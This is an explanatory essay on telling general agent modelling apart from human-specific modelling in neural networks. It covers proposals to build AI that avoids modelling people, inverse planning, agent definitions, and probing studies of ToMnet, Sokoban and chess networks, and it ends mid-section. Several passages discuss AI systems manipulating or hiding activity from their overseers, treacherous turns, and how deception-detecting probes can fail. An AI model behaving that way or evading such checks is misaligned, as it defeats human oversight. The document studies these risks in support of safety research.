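# Distinguishing general agent modeling from human-specific modeling in neural networks

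## The question and where it came from

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well at some task. The people who train it choose the task and the data but not what the network learns, and networks with different knowledge can score equally well. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of video from a building's corridors may contain physical knowledge of how things move and collide. It may also contain a general agent model, which is knowledge that lets it predict any goal-directed system from that system's goals, beliefs and options, and human-specific knowledge, which improves predictions about people beyond what a general agent model gives. Telling these last two apart is a problem in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute their outputs.

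In three hypothetical recordings, a door at the end of a corridor won't open because a cabinet has fallen behind it. In the first, a dog approaches the door because there is food in the room beyond. In the second, the corridor is a simulated copy, and a game program steers a character toward the room to score points. In the third, a person has come to fetch a coat.

Knowledge of physics applies to all of them in the same way. Mechanics can explain why a body of a certain weight and speed stops when it hits a door that doesn't open, but not why it then turns around and leaves through the garden.

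A general agent model explains the behavior of all three with one rule, once we fill in the right goal, beliefs and options for each. Suppose a second entrance leads into the room from the garden. The dog will go round if it has used that entrance before, and otherwise it will search or give up. The game character will take the shortest open route its program has found, and the person will do much the same.

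The person, though, first tries the handle again, slightly harder, and looks over one shoulder to see whether anyone noticed. If two strangers are already standing by the door, the person may wait behind them without asking what they are waiting for. None of this follows from wanting a coat, but human-specific knowledge would let the network predict it.

The border between general and human-specific modeling can move, because a general agent model with an added goal, such as not looking foolish, may also predict the glance over the shoulder. Any measurement of human-specific knowledge therefore depends on which general agent model is the baseline, and a poor baseline makes people look more peculiar than they are.

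### The case for leaving people out

The question grew out of a proposal to build advanced AI that models people as little as possible. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, made the case in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. They used "human models" to mean both models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences or approval, and models that imitate other parts of human thought and behaviour.

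Their main argument is about audits. Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design the mass transit of a new city. They first run it on invented city data, and the designs look good. If the system has a model of transit but not of people, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, it could pass the inspection with a bad design that looks good, and the engineers should expect to be fooled to the extent that such a design is easier to find than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this with a student who prepares from past exam papers. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well they understand the subject.

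They admitted that leaving people out does not remove the problem, because engineers who reject odd designs and debug the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that pass. But this selection acts only between versions, and they thought it was a weaker pressure than optimisation inside the system.

The essay's other main argument is that bugs do more damage in a system that knows a lot about people. Kumar and Garrabrant held that the first advanced system will probably differ from its plan in ways nobody intended, and that a system with a good psychological model of its operators can much more easily hide its activity from them or manipulate them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) makes the related point that theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, helps a system cooperate with people but is also necessary for many forms of deception.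 A general agent model also attributes beliefs and desires, so this version of the worry applies to more than knowledge of people.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not think their arguments were decisive. It is unclear how a superb theorem prover could be used to bring about a better future without telling some system what people want. Even tasks that seem unrelated to people contain some information about the people who designed them. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to do some tasks. They advised modeling people very well or not at all, and deciding early which to do.

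Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a training proposal called "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internals) to check that it is not modelling anything outside those subjects.

Hubinger thought STEM AI probably fails at outer alignment, meaning that people would not like a model that truly optimised the training objective. In the limit, the best problem solver would have instrumental goals that bring it into conflict with people. He saw more hope in inner alignment, which concerns what training actually produces. If the model never considers anything outside its sandbox, the dangerous behaviour may never develop. He expected the absence of human models to help, because modelling an agent such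 as a human makes a model more likely to become agent-like itself. That reason applies to modelling any agent. The sandbox alone is not enough, since a model that considers only scientific problems could still build other models that consider more.

He left open whether such training could compete with other approaches. The resulting AI would be narrow, though its use in protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other form of AI. The drawback he emphasized most is that STEM AI, unlike every other proposal on his list, cannot help with alignment research, because its safety depends on not modeling people and alignment research requires doing so. STEM AI could therefore produce powerful new technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

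### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

By 2021 Garrabrant had a different main reason. In a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, held that February and published in August, he explained that modelling people is "close" to manipulating them in the sense that an overseer looking at a system's internals would find it hard to tell which is going on. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish superintelligent thinking about physics from thinking about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about its overseers in order to do honest work for them from one that thinks about them in order to manipulate them. This is a reason to draw the line at all thinking about people, which researchers might at least learn to detect.

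Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as the permitted work gets closer to manipulation, but he was far more optimistic about oversight in general. He also objected to treating human modelling as yes-or-no, and proposed a scale from 0 to 10 instead. He argued that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its training feedback, so a physics system can do little human modelling even if people train it.

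Garrabrant persuaded Shah on one point, that feedback on how a system reached its answer carries more information about people than feedback on the answer alone. Shah guessed that this feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made up the number. For a sales or marketing system, it would add perhaps 1%, because the task already requires so much information about people.

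Shah's main objection to the plan follows from the same point. When people inspect and correct a system's reasoning, the system is likely to learn about those people. A ban on human models therefore gives up a kind of oversight that could make systems much safer. He had also argued, when the 2019 essay appeared, that the most useful systems will be the ones with the most information about what people want, and that such systems can model people. He was happy to steer AI toward physics and engineering and away from marketing, but he would not have put resources into the larger plan.

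Garrabrant replied that the two kinds of system carry different risks. A system that has to work out good reasoning without learning it from people may reason in ways nobody understands, while one that learns from people may be impossible to oversee in the way he wanted. He was not sure which was worse and wanted work on both. Shah granted that STEM AI looks safer for systems somewhat smarter than people, but he did not think this held for far more capable systems, which could learn about people quickly.

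Much of this disagreement comes from differences in temperament about oversight, and no experiment will settle it soon. A measurement would still help both men, because Garrabrant's plan needs a way to check whether a network is thinking about people, and Shah's scale is of little use unless someone can tell where a network falls on it.

### What a check could look at

One can test whether a credit-scoring network takes account of race by trying to read an applicant's race from the network's last layer. Garrabrant wanted a similar but much better test for whether a network is modeling humans.

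Such a test reads activations, the values that a network's layers compute while processing a particular input. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for one property of the input, though *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers also apply the word to single neurons and to elements of a learned dictionary. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this does not show that the network uses it. Researchers need a causal intervention to show that, which means changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

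*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that used both tools. They gave two small language models stories in which a character believes something false, and trained linear probes to read beliefs from the activations. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the probes had not been trained on. The beliefs that the models attributed to the characters also shifted with changes of wording that should not matter. The characters are people, but any agent can have a false belief, so the result fits a general agent model as well as it fits knowledge of human psychology.

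Research on probes also bears on Garrabrant's pessimism. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that linear probes can recognise strategic deception in cases not used for training, with a score of 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So some current networks do process honest and deceptive answers in detectably different ways. The paper also shows how such a probe can fail. In its experiment, a network has access to a one-bit truth and has instructions that prescribe an answer. If the prescribed answer is true in every training example, the labels for "true" and "prescribed" are identical, and the probe may have learned either. On deceptive cases, such probes scored near zero at the final layer, as if the network had stopped representing the truth. Probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases scored 1.000 there. These results are encouraging for oversight,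 though a one-bit game is much simpler than a superintelligent system manipulating its overseer.

### Why knowledge of agents in general complicates the plan

The most direct way to avoid human-specific knowledge is to keep human data out of training. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world was much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video, and Garrabrant later gave a Go program as an example of an AI that does not model people. Self-play keeps human data out by training an agent only on games against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes past versions among the copies. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero plays itself with the help of a look-ahead search, trains its network on the resulting games, and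 uses the improved network to play the next round.

The contrasting method is human imitation, which trains a network to predict the actions people took. Methods called self-play can also use human data. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses methods in which a language model competes against its earlier versions to imitate a fixed set of demonstrations. If people wrote the demonstrations, the model is learning from human data.

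David Silver, who worked on the game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, now wants to take their methods much further. He founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence by trial and error, without relying mainly on internet text, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company had a valuation of $5 billion by September 2026.

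A system of this sort might never process a human sentence and still contain a lot of information about agents, since it trained entirely against an opponent. This makes it harder to check whether a system represents people in particular. Suppose researchers fit a linear probe to distinguish passages about people from passages about rocks and rivers. Every agent in the examples is a person, so "person" and "agent" are the same label, just as "true" and "prescribed" were in the one-bit game. The probe may then fire on a chess opponent or a foraging crow. If it does, overseers would stop harmless systems or learn to ignore the alarm.

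If researchers instead tune the detector to human peculiarities, such as the second try at the door handle, it may miss a network that models its operator as a generic agent, something that wants certain results, sees certain screens and can press a certain button. That model may be all a system needs to hide an action from the operator. A listener suggested to Garrabrant and Shah that a system that reasons about agency might attack whoever runs it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant answered that thinking about agents in general is "already scary, but not as scary". Shah said that if the aim is to exclude all reasoning that could support a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can act against its operators, then reasoning about agents in general should probably be excluded too.

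That would make the plan much harder to carry out. Garrabrant did not know whether a system can do anything very powerful without thinking about agents, and he said that if it cannot, a lot of plans are doomed. If a network has to keep its general knowledge of agents, overseers need to know how much knowledge about people it contains beyond that. Another listener nearly defined this quantity when he suggested measuring the information a system shares with humans after discounting what physics and other background facts explain. If the background facts also include a general model of agents, what remains is human-specific knowledge. Garrabrant objected that nobody can compute such a quantity directly for a real system, so researchers have to approximate it by looking inside the system.

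## What a general model of an agent contains

Researchers must specify a general agent model before they can measure what a network contains about people beyond it. The model has five parts. A goal is a state of the world that the agent tries to bring about, beliefs are its picture of the current world, and options are the actions open to it. A planner computes which options lead to the goal if the beliefs are true, and a noise level sets how often the agent does something else. For the dog at the jammed door, the planner's output is the garden route, and the noise level includes the chance that the dog follows a smell instead.

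### Inferring a goal from actions

The usual rule is noisy rationality, the assumption that an agent picks better actions more often. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used this version of it:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action given the goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An option's probability is its score divided by the total for all the options. An action's value is the negative of the average total penalty the agent incurs in reaching the goal when it starts with that action. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best option. At β = 0 it picks at random, and its choices become more reliable as β grows.

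This formula goes from goals to actions. An observer usually has the actions and wants the goal, and can get it from Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is how probable each goal seemed before the agent moved. Baker and colleagues call the method inverse planning.

Suppose a dog stands in a yard of square paving stones and can step north, south, east or west. A bowl of food lies three squares east and three north, and a ball lies three squares west and three north. Each step has a reward of −1. If the dog wants the bowl, a step north or east has a value of −6 because it begins a six-step route, while a step south or west has a value of −8 because it makes the route eight steps long. With β at 0.55, a useful step is about three times as probable as a wasted one, because exp(0.55 × 2) is about 3. There are two of each, so each useful step has a probability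 of about 3/8 and each wasted one about 1/8. If the dog wants the ball, the useful steps are north and west.

The observer starts with no idea which it is. The dog goes north, then east, then east again.

| Observed step | Probability if it wants the bowl | Probability if it wants the ball | Probability that it wants the bowl, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.50 |
| East | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
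| East | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.90 |

The step north is useful for both goals, so it carries no information about which one the agent has. With β twice as high, the last column would be 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, since a reliable agent rarely wastes a step. The observer can also predict the next step by averaging over the two goals, which gives a probability of 0.35 for another step east and 0.15 for a step west.

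Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed 16 participants a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, paused the animation, and asked how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall, participants gave lower ratings to goals it could have reached faster through the gap. A model in which the dot's goal could change partway had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' ratings, but a crude rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved toward reached 0.96. Another of their experiments gives better evidence for planning. Participants watched several routes and then predicted a new one. The best planning model, which allowed for stops along the way, correlated with their predictions at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the crude rule.

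These figures describe how people judge agents, not how agents behave. The experimenters told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so people were evidently willing to use inverse planning on something that wasn't human.

### When the agent's map is out of date

In the models of those mazes, the agent could see everything, so its beliefs always matched the world. To allow for false beliefs, the planner has to start from the state the agent believes the world is in. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does this by scoring each action by the cost of the best plan from the believed state. The observer then infers the agent's goal and beliefs together.

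Suppose the dog's owner swapped the bowl and the ball during the night, so the food is now in the northwest. The dog again goes north, east, east. An observer who ignores beliefs will assign a probability of 0.90 to the dog wanting the ball. A second observer thinks it 90% likely that the dog slept through the swap, and so considers four combinations of goal and map. The probability that the dog wants the food and has the old map is 0.81. The probability that it wants the ball is 0.09 with the old map and 0.09 with the new one, and the probability that it wants the food and has the new map is 0.01. Adding the two food cases gives a probability of 0.82 that the dog wants the food, so it is probably walking away from its goal by mistake.

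An observer who doesn't know whether the dog saw the swap learns nothing about its goal from these steps. A dog that wants the food and has the old map takes the same steps as a dog that wants the ball and has the new one, at least until it arrives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same problem in AI systems, where researchers can often observe only the actions and are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. Telling the possibilities apart requires evidence beyond the actions, such as where the dog slept.

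Someone also has to decide which of these variables are needed in a given case. *AutoToM* (2025) automates that choice by proposing a model of the agent and adjusting it step by step.

### Telling agents from other things

An observer who uses inverse planning assumes that the observed system is an agent. The method would return a goal even for a falling stone, so researchers have proposed several tests to rule out such cases.

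The oldest general model covered here is informal. *True Believers* (1981), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes the intentional stance, a way of predicting what a thing will do. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. The observer first assumes perfect rationality and revises downward as needed. Dennett held that anything this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies this to any such system "whatever its innards".

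Dennett answered the worry that everything would count as an agent by arguing that attributing beliefs and desires to something like a lectern adds no predictive power. One could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but everyone already knew it would stay put.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the idea into a calculation. It compares two descriptions of a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts by rule to its last move and whatever is in front of it. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons, with some errors. Each description starts with a probability of 50%, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities based on the triangle's moves. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than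 200 million to one that it was a device. It also counted as a device when it turned at every wall. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, it still counted as an agent, because the device description explained that path even worse. When it moved at random, both descriptions explained its path poorly, but the device description was more probable, at 92%.

A purely reactive system can pass this test. For example, AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without any search. Describing it mechanically would take an enormous list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot of its behavior.

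Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected in *Discovering Agents* that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that blocks a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow, but only because it happens to be the right size. They proposed that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

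Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, so the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time by going right. A researcher then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. If the mouse goes left once it has had time to learn of the change, it is an agent. The researcher can also test which things the mouse wants for their own sake. If the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, then it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

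Oddly, this definition generally excludes a trained network with frozen weights, because the network won't adapt if someone changes what its actions do, but it includes the training process that produced the network. Similarly, a thermostat counts as an agent only together with its designers.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score. The method takes a possible goal, finds the β at which the noisy-rationality formula best predicts the system, and measures how much better that prediction is than a random guess, on a logarithmic scale. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that picks at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to happen by chance. The score depends heavily on which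 goals the researcher considers. If a system's own output counts as a possible goal, every system that follows a fixed rule gets the top score, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would be pointless.

A clumsy agent scores low on this measure even if it is trying hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully. A weak model that does its best gets the full score of 1.

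Critics doubt that any such test finds a real property. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw the line between the agent and its surroundings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as unfinished work. These doubts matter a great deal for deciding whether a chatbot really has goals, but less for finding out what a network has learned. A network that predicts dogs and game programs by assigning them goals contains a general agent model, whether or not they really have goals.

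### Is the general model just a model of people?

None of these definitions refers to human beings. Orseau and colleagues need a reward function and an error rate, Kenton and colleagues need variables that an experimenter can change, and MacDermott and colleagues need a utility function and β. Dennett's rule is to attribute to the system whatever beliefs and desires it ought to have.

One could object that the general model is still a model of people. Baker and colleagues started from "belief-desire psychology", the everyday theory people use to understand each other, and checked their formulas against human judgments. If the general agent model is a rough model of a person, then "knowledge beyond the general agent model" only measures how rough that model is.

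The way to test this is to try the model on things that are not people. Dennett thought that the intentional stance works on most mammals, and also on birds, fish, reptiles, insects and spiders. People design better traps by reasoning about what an animal knows and wants to avoid. He wrote that even a clam keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. But these are everyday observations, and he applied the stance loosely enough to include apple trees and lightning. The mice in the formal papers are imaginary. The model therefore plausibly fits animals, but these works do not measure how well the formula fits a real animal.

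Programs give better evidence. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win can discard the rest, whether the player is a person or a computer. One branch of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) even builds agents that choose their actions by the noisy-rationality formula. The formula describes these agents exactly, while people depart from it systematically, which suggests that it is not a model of people in particular.

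The noisy-rationality formula does not depend on human data either. MacDermott and colleagues derive it from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible beyond what is known. If we know only how well an agent does at its goal on average, the guess about its behaviour that assumes the least is the noisy-rationality formula, with β set to match that average.

The objection does apply to what researchers put into the model. Inverse planning needs a list of possible goals and a cost for each action, and people tend to base these on their own lives. Dennett's starting list of desires for people contains survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. This list would fit a spider poorly and would be useless for a Go program. When human goals and costs are the default, every other agent looks like an exception, and some human-specific knowledge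 is treated as part of the general model.

### Three ways a network could store knowledge of people

A network can make the same mistake, because even when a theory applies to all agents, the network may store it in a form that applies only to some. It could store the theory in at least three ways.

Under the shared-model hypothesis, the network has one general agent model and adjusts it when the agent is a person. The adjustment could be an extra goal (such as not looking foolish), a lower β, or a limit on how far ahead the planner searches. In the jammed door example, the network would use the same planner for the dog and the person, then add the glance over the shoulder for the person.

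The separate-model hypothesis is that the network predicts people with one set of computations and other agents with another. The network would then have to learn twice that an agent who finds a door blocked will look for another way in. This is wasteful, but it could happen if the training data about people looked very different from the data about other agents, the way novels look different from records of chess games.

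The human-template hypothesis is that the network has only one model, learned from people, and applies it to every agent. Such a network would predict that the dog will look embarrassed at the door, unless it had also learned to leave out such human habits when modeling dogs. Psychologists similarly disagree about whether people understand others through a theory of how agents act or by simulating them with their own planning. Baker and colleagues noted that their models fit either view, so the participants who judged the aliens consistently may have imagined themselves in the maze.

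A language model trained mostly on human writing could easily end up with a human template. It could also mix the three arrangements, for example by using one planner for people and animals while handling chess separately. Researchers cannot tell which arrangement a network has from good predictions alone, but damaging part of the network should cause different failures under each one. A network trained without any human data cannot have a human template, so if it predicts agents well, it must have learned about goals and plans from something else.

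## How networks learn about goals and plans without human data

Without human data, a network can learn about goals and plans by watching other programs, working alongside them or training on written records of their searches. It can also practise on puzzles alone. These methods do not all teach the same thing. A network that can plan its own moves may still be unable to predict another agent's plans. The most direct way to learn a general agent model is to watch other agents.

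### Watching artificial agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet solely to predict the behaviour of artificial agents. They gave it recordings of the agents moving around small grids with walls and coloured objects, but no information about the agents' goals. One part of ToMnet compresses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that represents the agent's character. Another part does the same for the episode in progress. A third combines both lists with the current grid to predict the agent's next step, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

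In one experiment, the agents planned perfectly. Each had its own fixed rewards for four objects, usually with a strong favourite, and incurred a small penalty for every move. Representing goals was useful because the walls and objects were in new random positions each time. The turns an agent took in one maze were little help in predicting its path through the next, but its favourite object stayed the same. When the researchers limited ToMnet's character embedding, its summary of each agent, to two numbers, agents with the same favourite ended up close together, even when ToMnet was trained only to predict the next step.

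The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a much higher penalty for moving, so that these agents generally took whatever was nearest. A long detour to the orange object now showed that an agent strongly preferred it, while a short trip to a nearby object revealed very little about the agent's preferences. After a single episode, ToMnet's predictions followed this logic. Inverse planning uses the same trade-off between penalties and rewards, but nobody had written its formula into the network.

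Another experiment tested how general such a model is, using agents that moved at random according to fixed habits. In some populations each agent made nearly the same move every time, and in others the agents were less predictable. A ToMnet trained on one population predicted new agents from that population better than agents from another, while a ToMnet trained on a mixture learned to account for both kinds. The model was about as general as the range of agents in its training data, so a network trained only on perfect planners may predict a clumsy one poorly.

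Rabinowitz and colleagues also used agents that were themselves neural networks. Some were blind, some could see the squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet could use past behaviour to tell the types apart, and it predicted, for example, that a blind agent would keep going until it hit a wall. It also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that follows the wall on its left and one that follows the wall on its right. The researchers could see this split only after adding a training penalty that limited how much information the character could hold. Without the penalty, they found it difficult to discern any structure in the numbers. A network can therefore classify agents in a way that people cannot see when they inspect it.

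### The false-belief test

The best-known experiment in the paper copies the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. In the grid version, an agent sees its favourite object but must first walk to another square. When it arrives, the objects on the grid sometimes swap places. The agent can see only two squares in each direction, so it often misses the swap and heads back to the old location. ToMnet sees the whole grid, so it has to predict the agent's behaviour from what the agent could have known.

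ToMnet mostly predicted the agent's reactions to swaps correctly. When a swap happened near the agent, ToMnet predicted a change of course, and when it happened far away, ToMnet predicted that the agent would carry on much as before. Its predictions changed more gradually with distance than the agent's actual behaviour did, because it still predicted some effect from distant swaps. The results were much the same when the training data contained no swaps, so ToMnet can't have memorised how agents react to them.

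Part of this would follow from a simpler rule that more distant changes have less effect on an agent's next step. Two other results make that rule less convincing as a full explanation. ToMnet predicted that agents who didn't see a swap would correct themselves later. When agents differed in how far they could see, it also inferred each one's range from past behaviour. The evidence still consists of predictions, without a causal intervention to show that anything inside ToMnet works as a belief.

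The researchers also trained a version of ToMnet to report agents' beliefs explicitly. The agents stated where they thought each object was, and the researchers used these statements as labels. The result shows that a network can learn to infer agents' beliefs from labeled examples, but not that it would do so without such labels.

Most later systems build the distinction in. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places, some of which they may wrongly believe to be closed. Their network has separate outputs for desires and beliefs, each trained on the true values from the simulation, and it predicts the destination from these outputs and the path so far. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with a preference for another activity shifts the predicted destination to match. Marking a place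 as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs makes it a less likely destination, though this effect is less clear. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) similarly trains a network on labelled intentions, such as the intention to pick up an onion. These designs are easier to inspect and edit than ToMnet, but because people chose the categories, they are weak evidence about what a network learns without those labels.

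### Acting alongside other agents

An agent that works with others has a practical reason to model them, even if nobody trains it to predict anything. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) studied this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup in a shared kitchen. The learning cook was a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next, and it was trained only on reward for the team's results. Its partners were programs that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. The learner could tell its partner which job to do.

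The learner had no direct access to these speeds, but linear probes could decode them from its memory, even for unfamiliar partners. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the learner saw more of its partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through, output recovered and the learner reassigned the jobs.

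The probes worked best when the learner had trained with varied partners and could direct them. When the learner could not direct its partners, the probes did much worse, even worse than for a learner that had trained with only one partner. This supports the paper's claim that a network learns about others when the knowledge affects what it should do. But the memory of the learner trained with one partner still carried some information about partners' speed, even though that learner had no need to tell partners apart. A slow partner leaves the kitchen in a different state, and the probes may be detecting that instead of a model of the partner. The study did not test this by changing the memory and observing how the learner assigns jobs.

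The learner also represents only part of an agent. It represents a partner's speed, which is an ability. It did not have to infer the partner's goal, because that goal was always the job the learner had assigned. The experiments did not test whether the learner represented the partner's beliefs.

Hidden information is harder to find. *SkyNet* (2026) describes probes that tried to predict the total of an opponent's face-down cards from the internal representations of an agent playing a card game. The scores were R² values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the ordinary agent scored below zero. Extra training meant to encourage the agent to track hidden information raised the score to 0.168, but only in one of the representations tested. Even that would be knowledge of the opponent's cards, not of the opponent's beliefs or intentions.

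Looking for intentions is also difficult because it isn't obvious what to probe for. Designers of agents that model their opponents usually choose one thing to stand for intent, such as the opponent's next action or a future state of the game. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) found that no single choice works for every task and environment. A probe for the opponent's next action could therefore fail on a network that represents the opponent's longer-term aim instead.

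### Planning alone: Sokoban

The best evidence about what happens inside a network comes from networks that plan their own actions. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Planning ahead helps because boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push against a wall can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or explicit model of what its moves do. For each square, the researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the player would later step there and from which side, and whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the board itself, so the network had computed information about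 its future moves that a linear probe could not easily read from the board.

Together, the probes' outputs form a map of intended routes, which changes before the player acts. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and when a short route turns out to be blocked, the network sometimes replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the map more accurately predicted what the player would eventually do. During training, the map became accurate at about the same time as the network began to solve more levels when given extra time.

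To test whether the map affects behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its direction for the desired move to those at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. They repeated the test with random directions of similar size for comparison.

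| Layer changed | Player takes long route: probe directions | Player takes long route: random directions | Box takes long route: probe directions | Box takes long route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between attempts, so a success rate of 56% is less impressive than it looks. The third-layer results are hard to explain unless the network follows the plan decoded with the probes.

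Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square. In many of them, a high number means that the player or a box will later leave that square in a particular direction. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold the plan. Deleting what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels, they also did this to 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which cut it by 41.3%.

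The network's weights extend each route one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes start from the same square, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The main parts of this mechanism also appeared in four separately trained networks.

These results are a reason for caution about probes, because earlier probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Redirecting the player with those probes worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% when using the channels that the researchers had identified directly. For boxes the gap was small, with 82.5% for the probes and 86.3% for the channels.

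The network also did not learn quite the goal that its designers set. Training penalised every step, but the plan channels do not record how long a route is. The network usually chooses the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the player take the longer of two routes.

This doesn't mean the network could predict what another Sokoban player would do, since it never encountered one. The targets' positions change between levels, but the goal is always to fill them, so the network doesn't need to represent a goal that could differ between players. It has learned the planning part of a general agent model, but not how to apply it to other agents.

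### Planning against an opponent: Leela

Chess adds another agent with its own plan. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches through possible moves, but the researchers switched the search off, so the network scored every legal move in a single pass. They tested it on 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent makes the second and the player makes the third.

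"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studied the chess network Leela mainly through activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Each chess puzzle was paired with a slightly altered position that had a different best move, with the alteration chosen so that it barely affected a weaker network's output. Leela was then run on the original puzzle, but with the activations on a single square replaced by those from the altered position. If Leela became less likely to choose the right first move, that square had held information the network needed.

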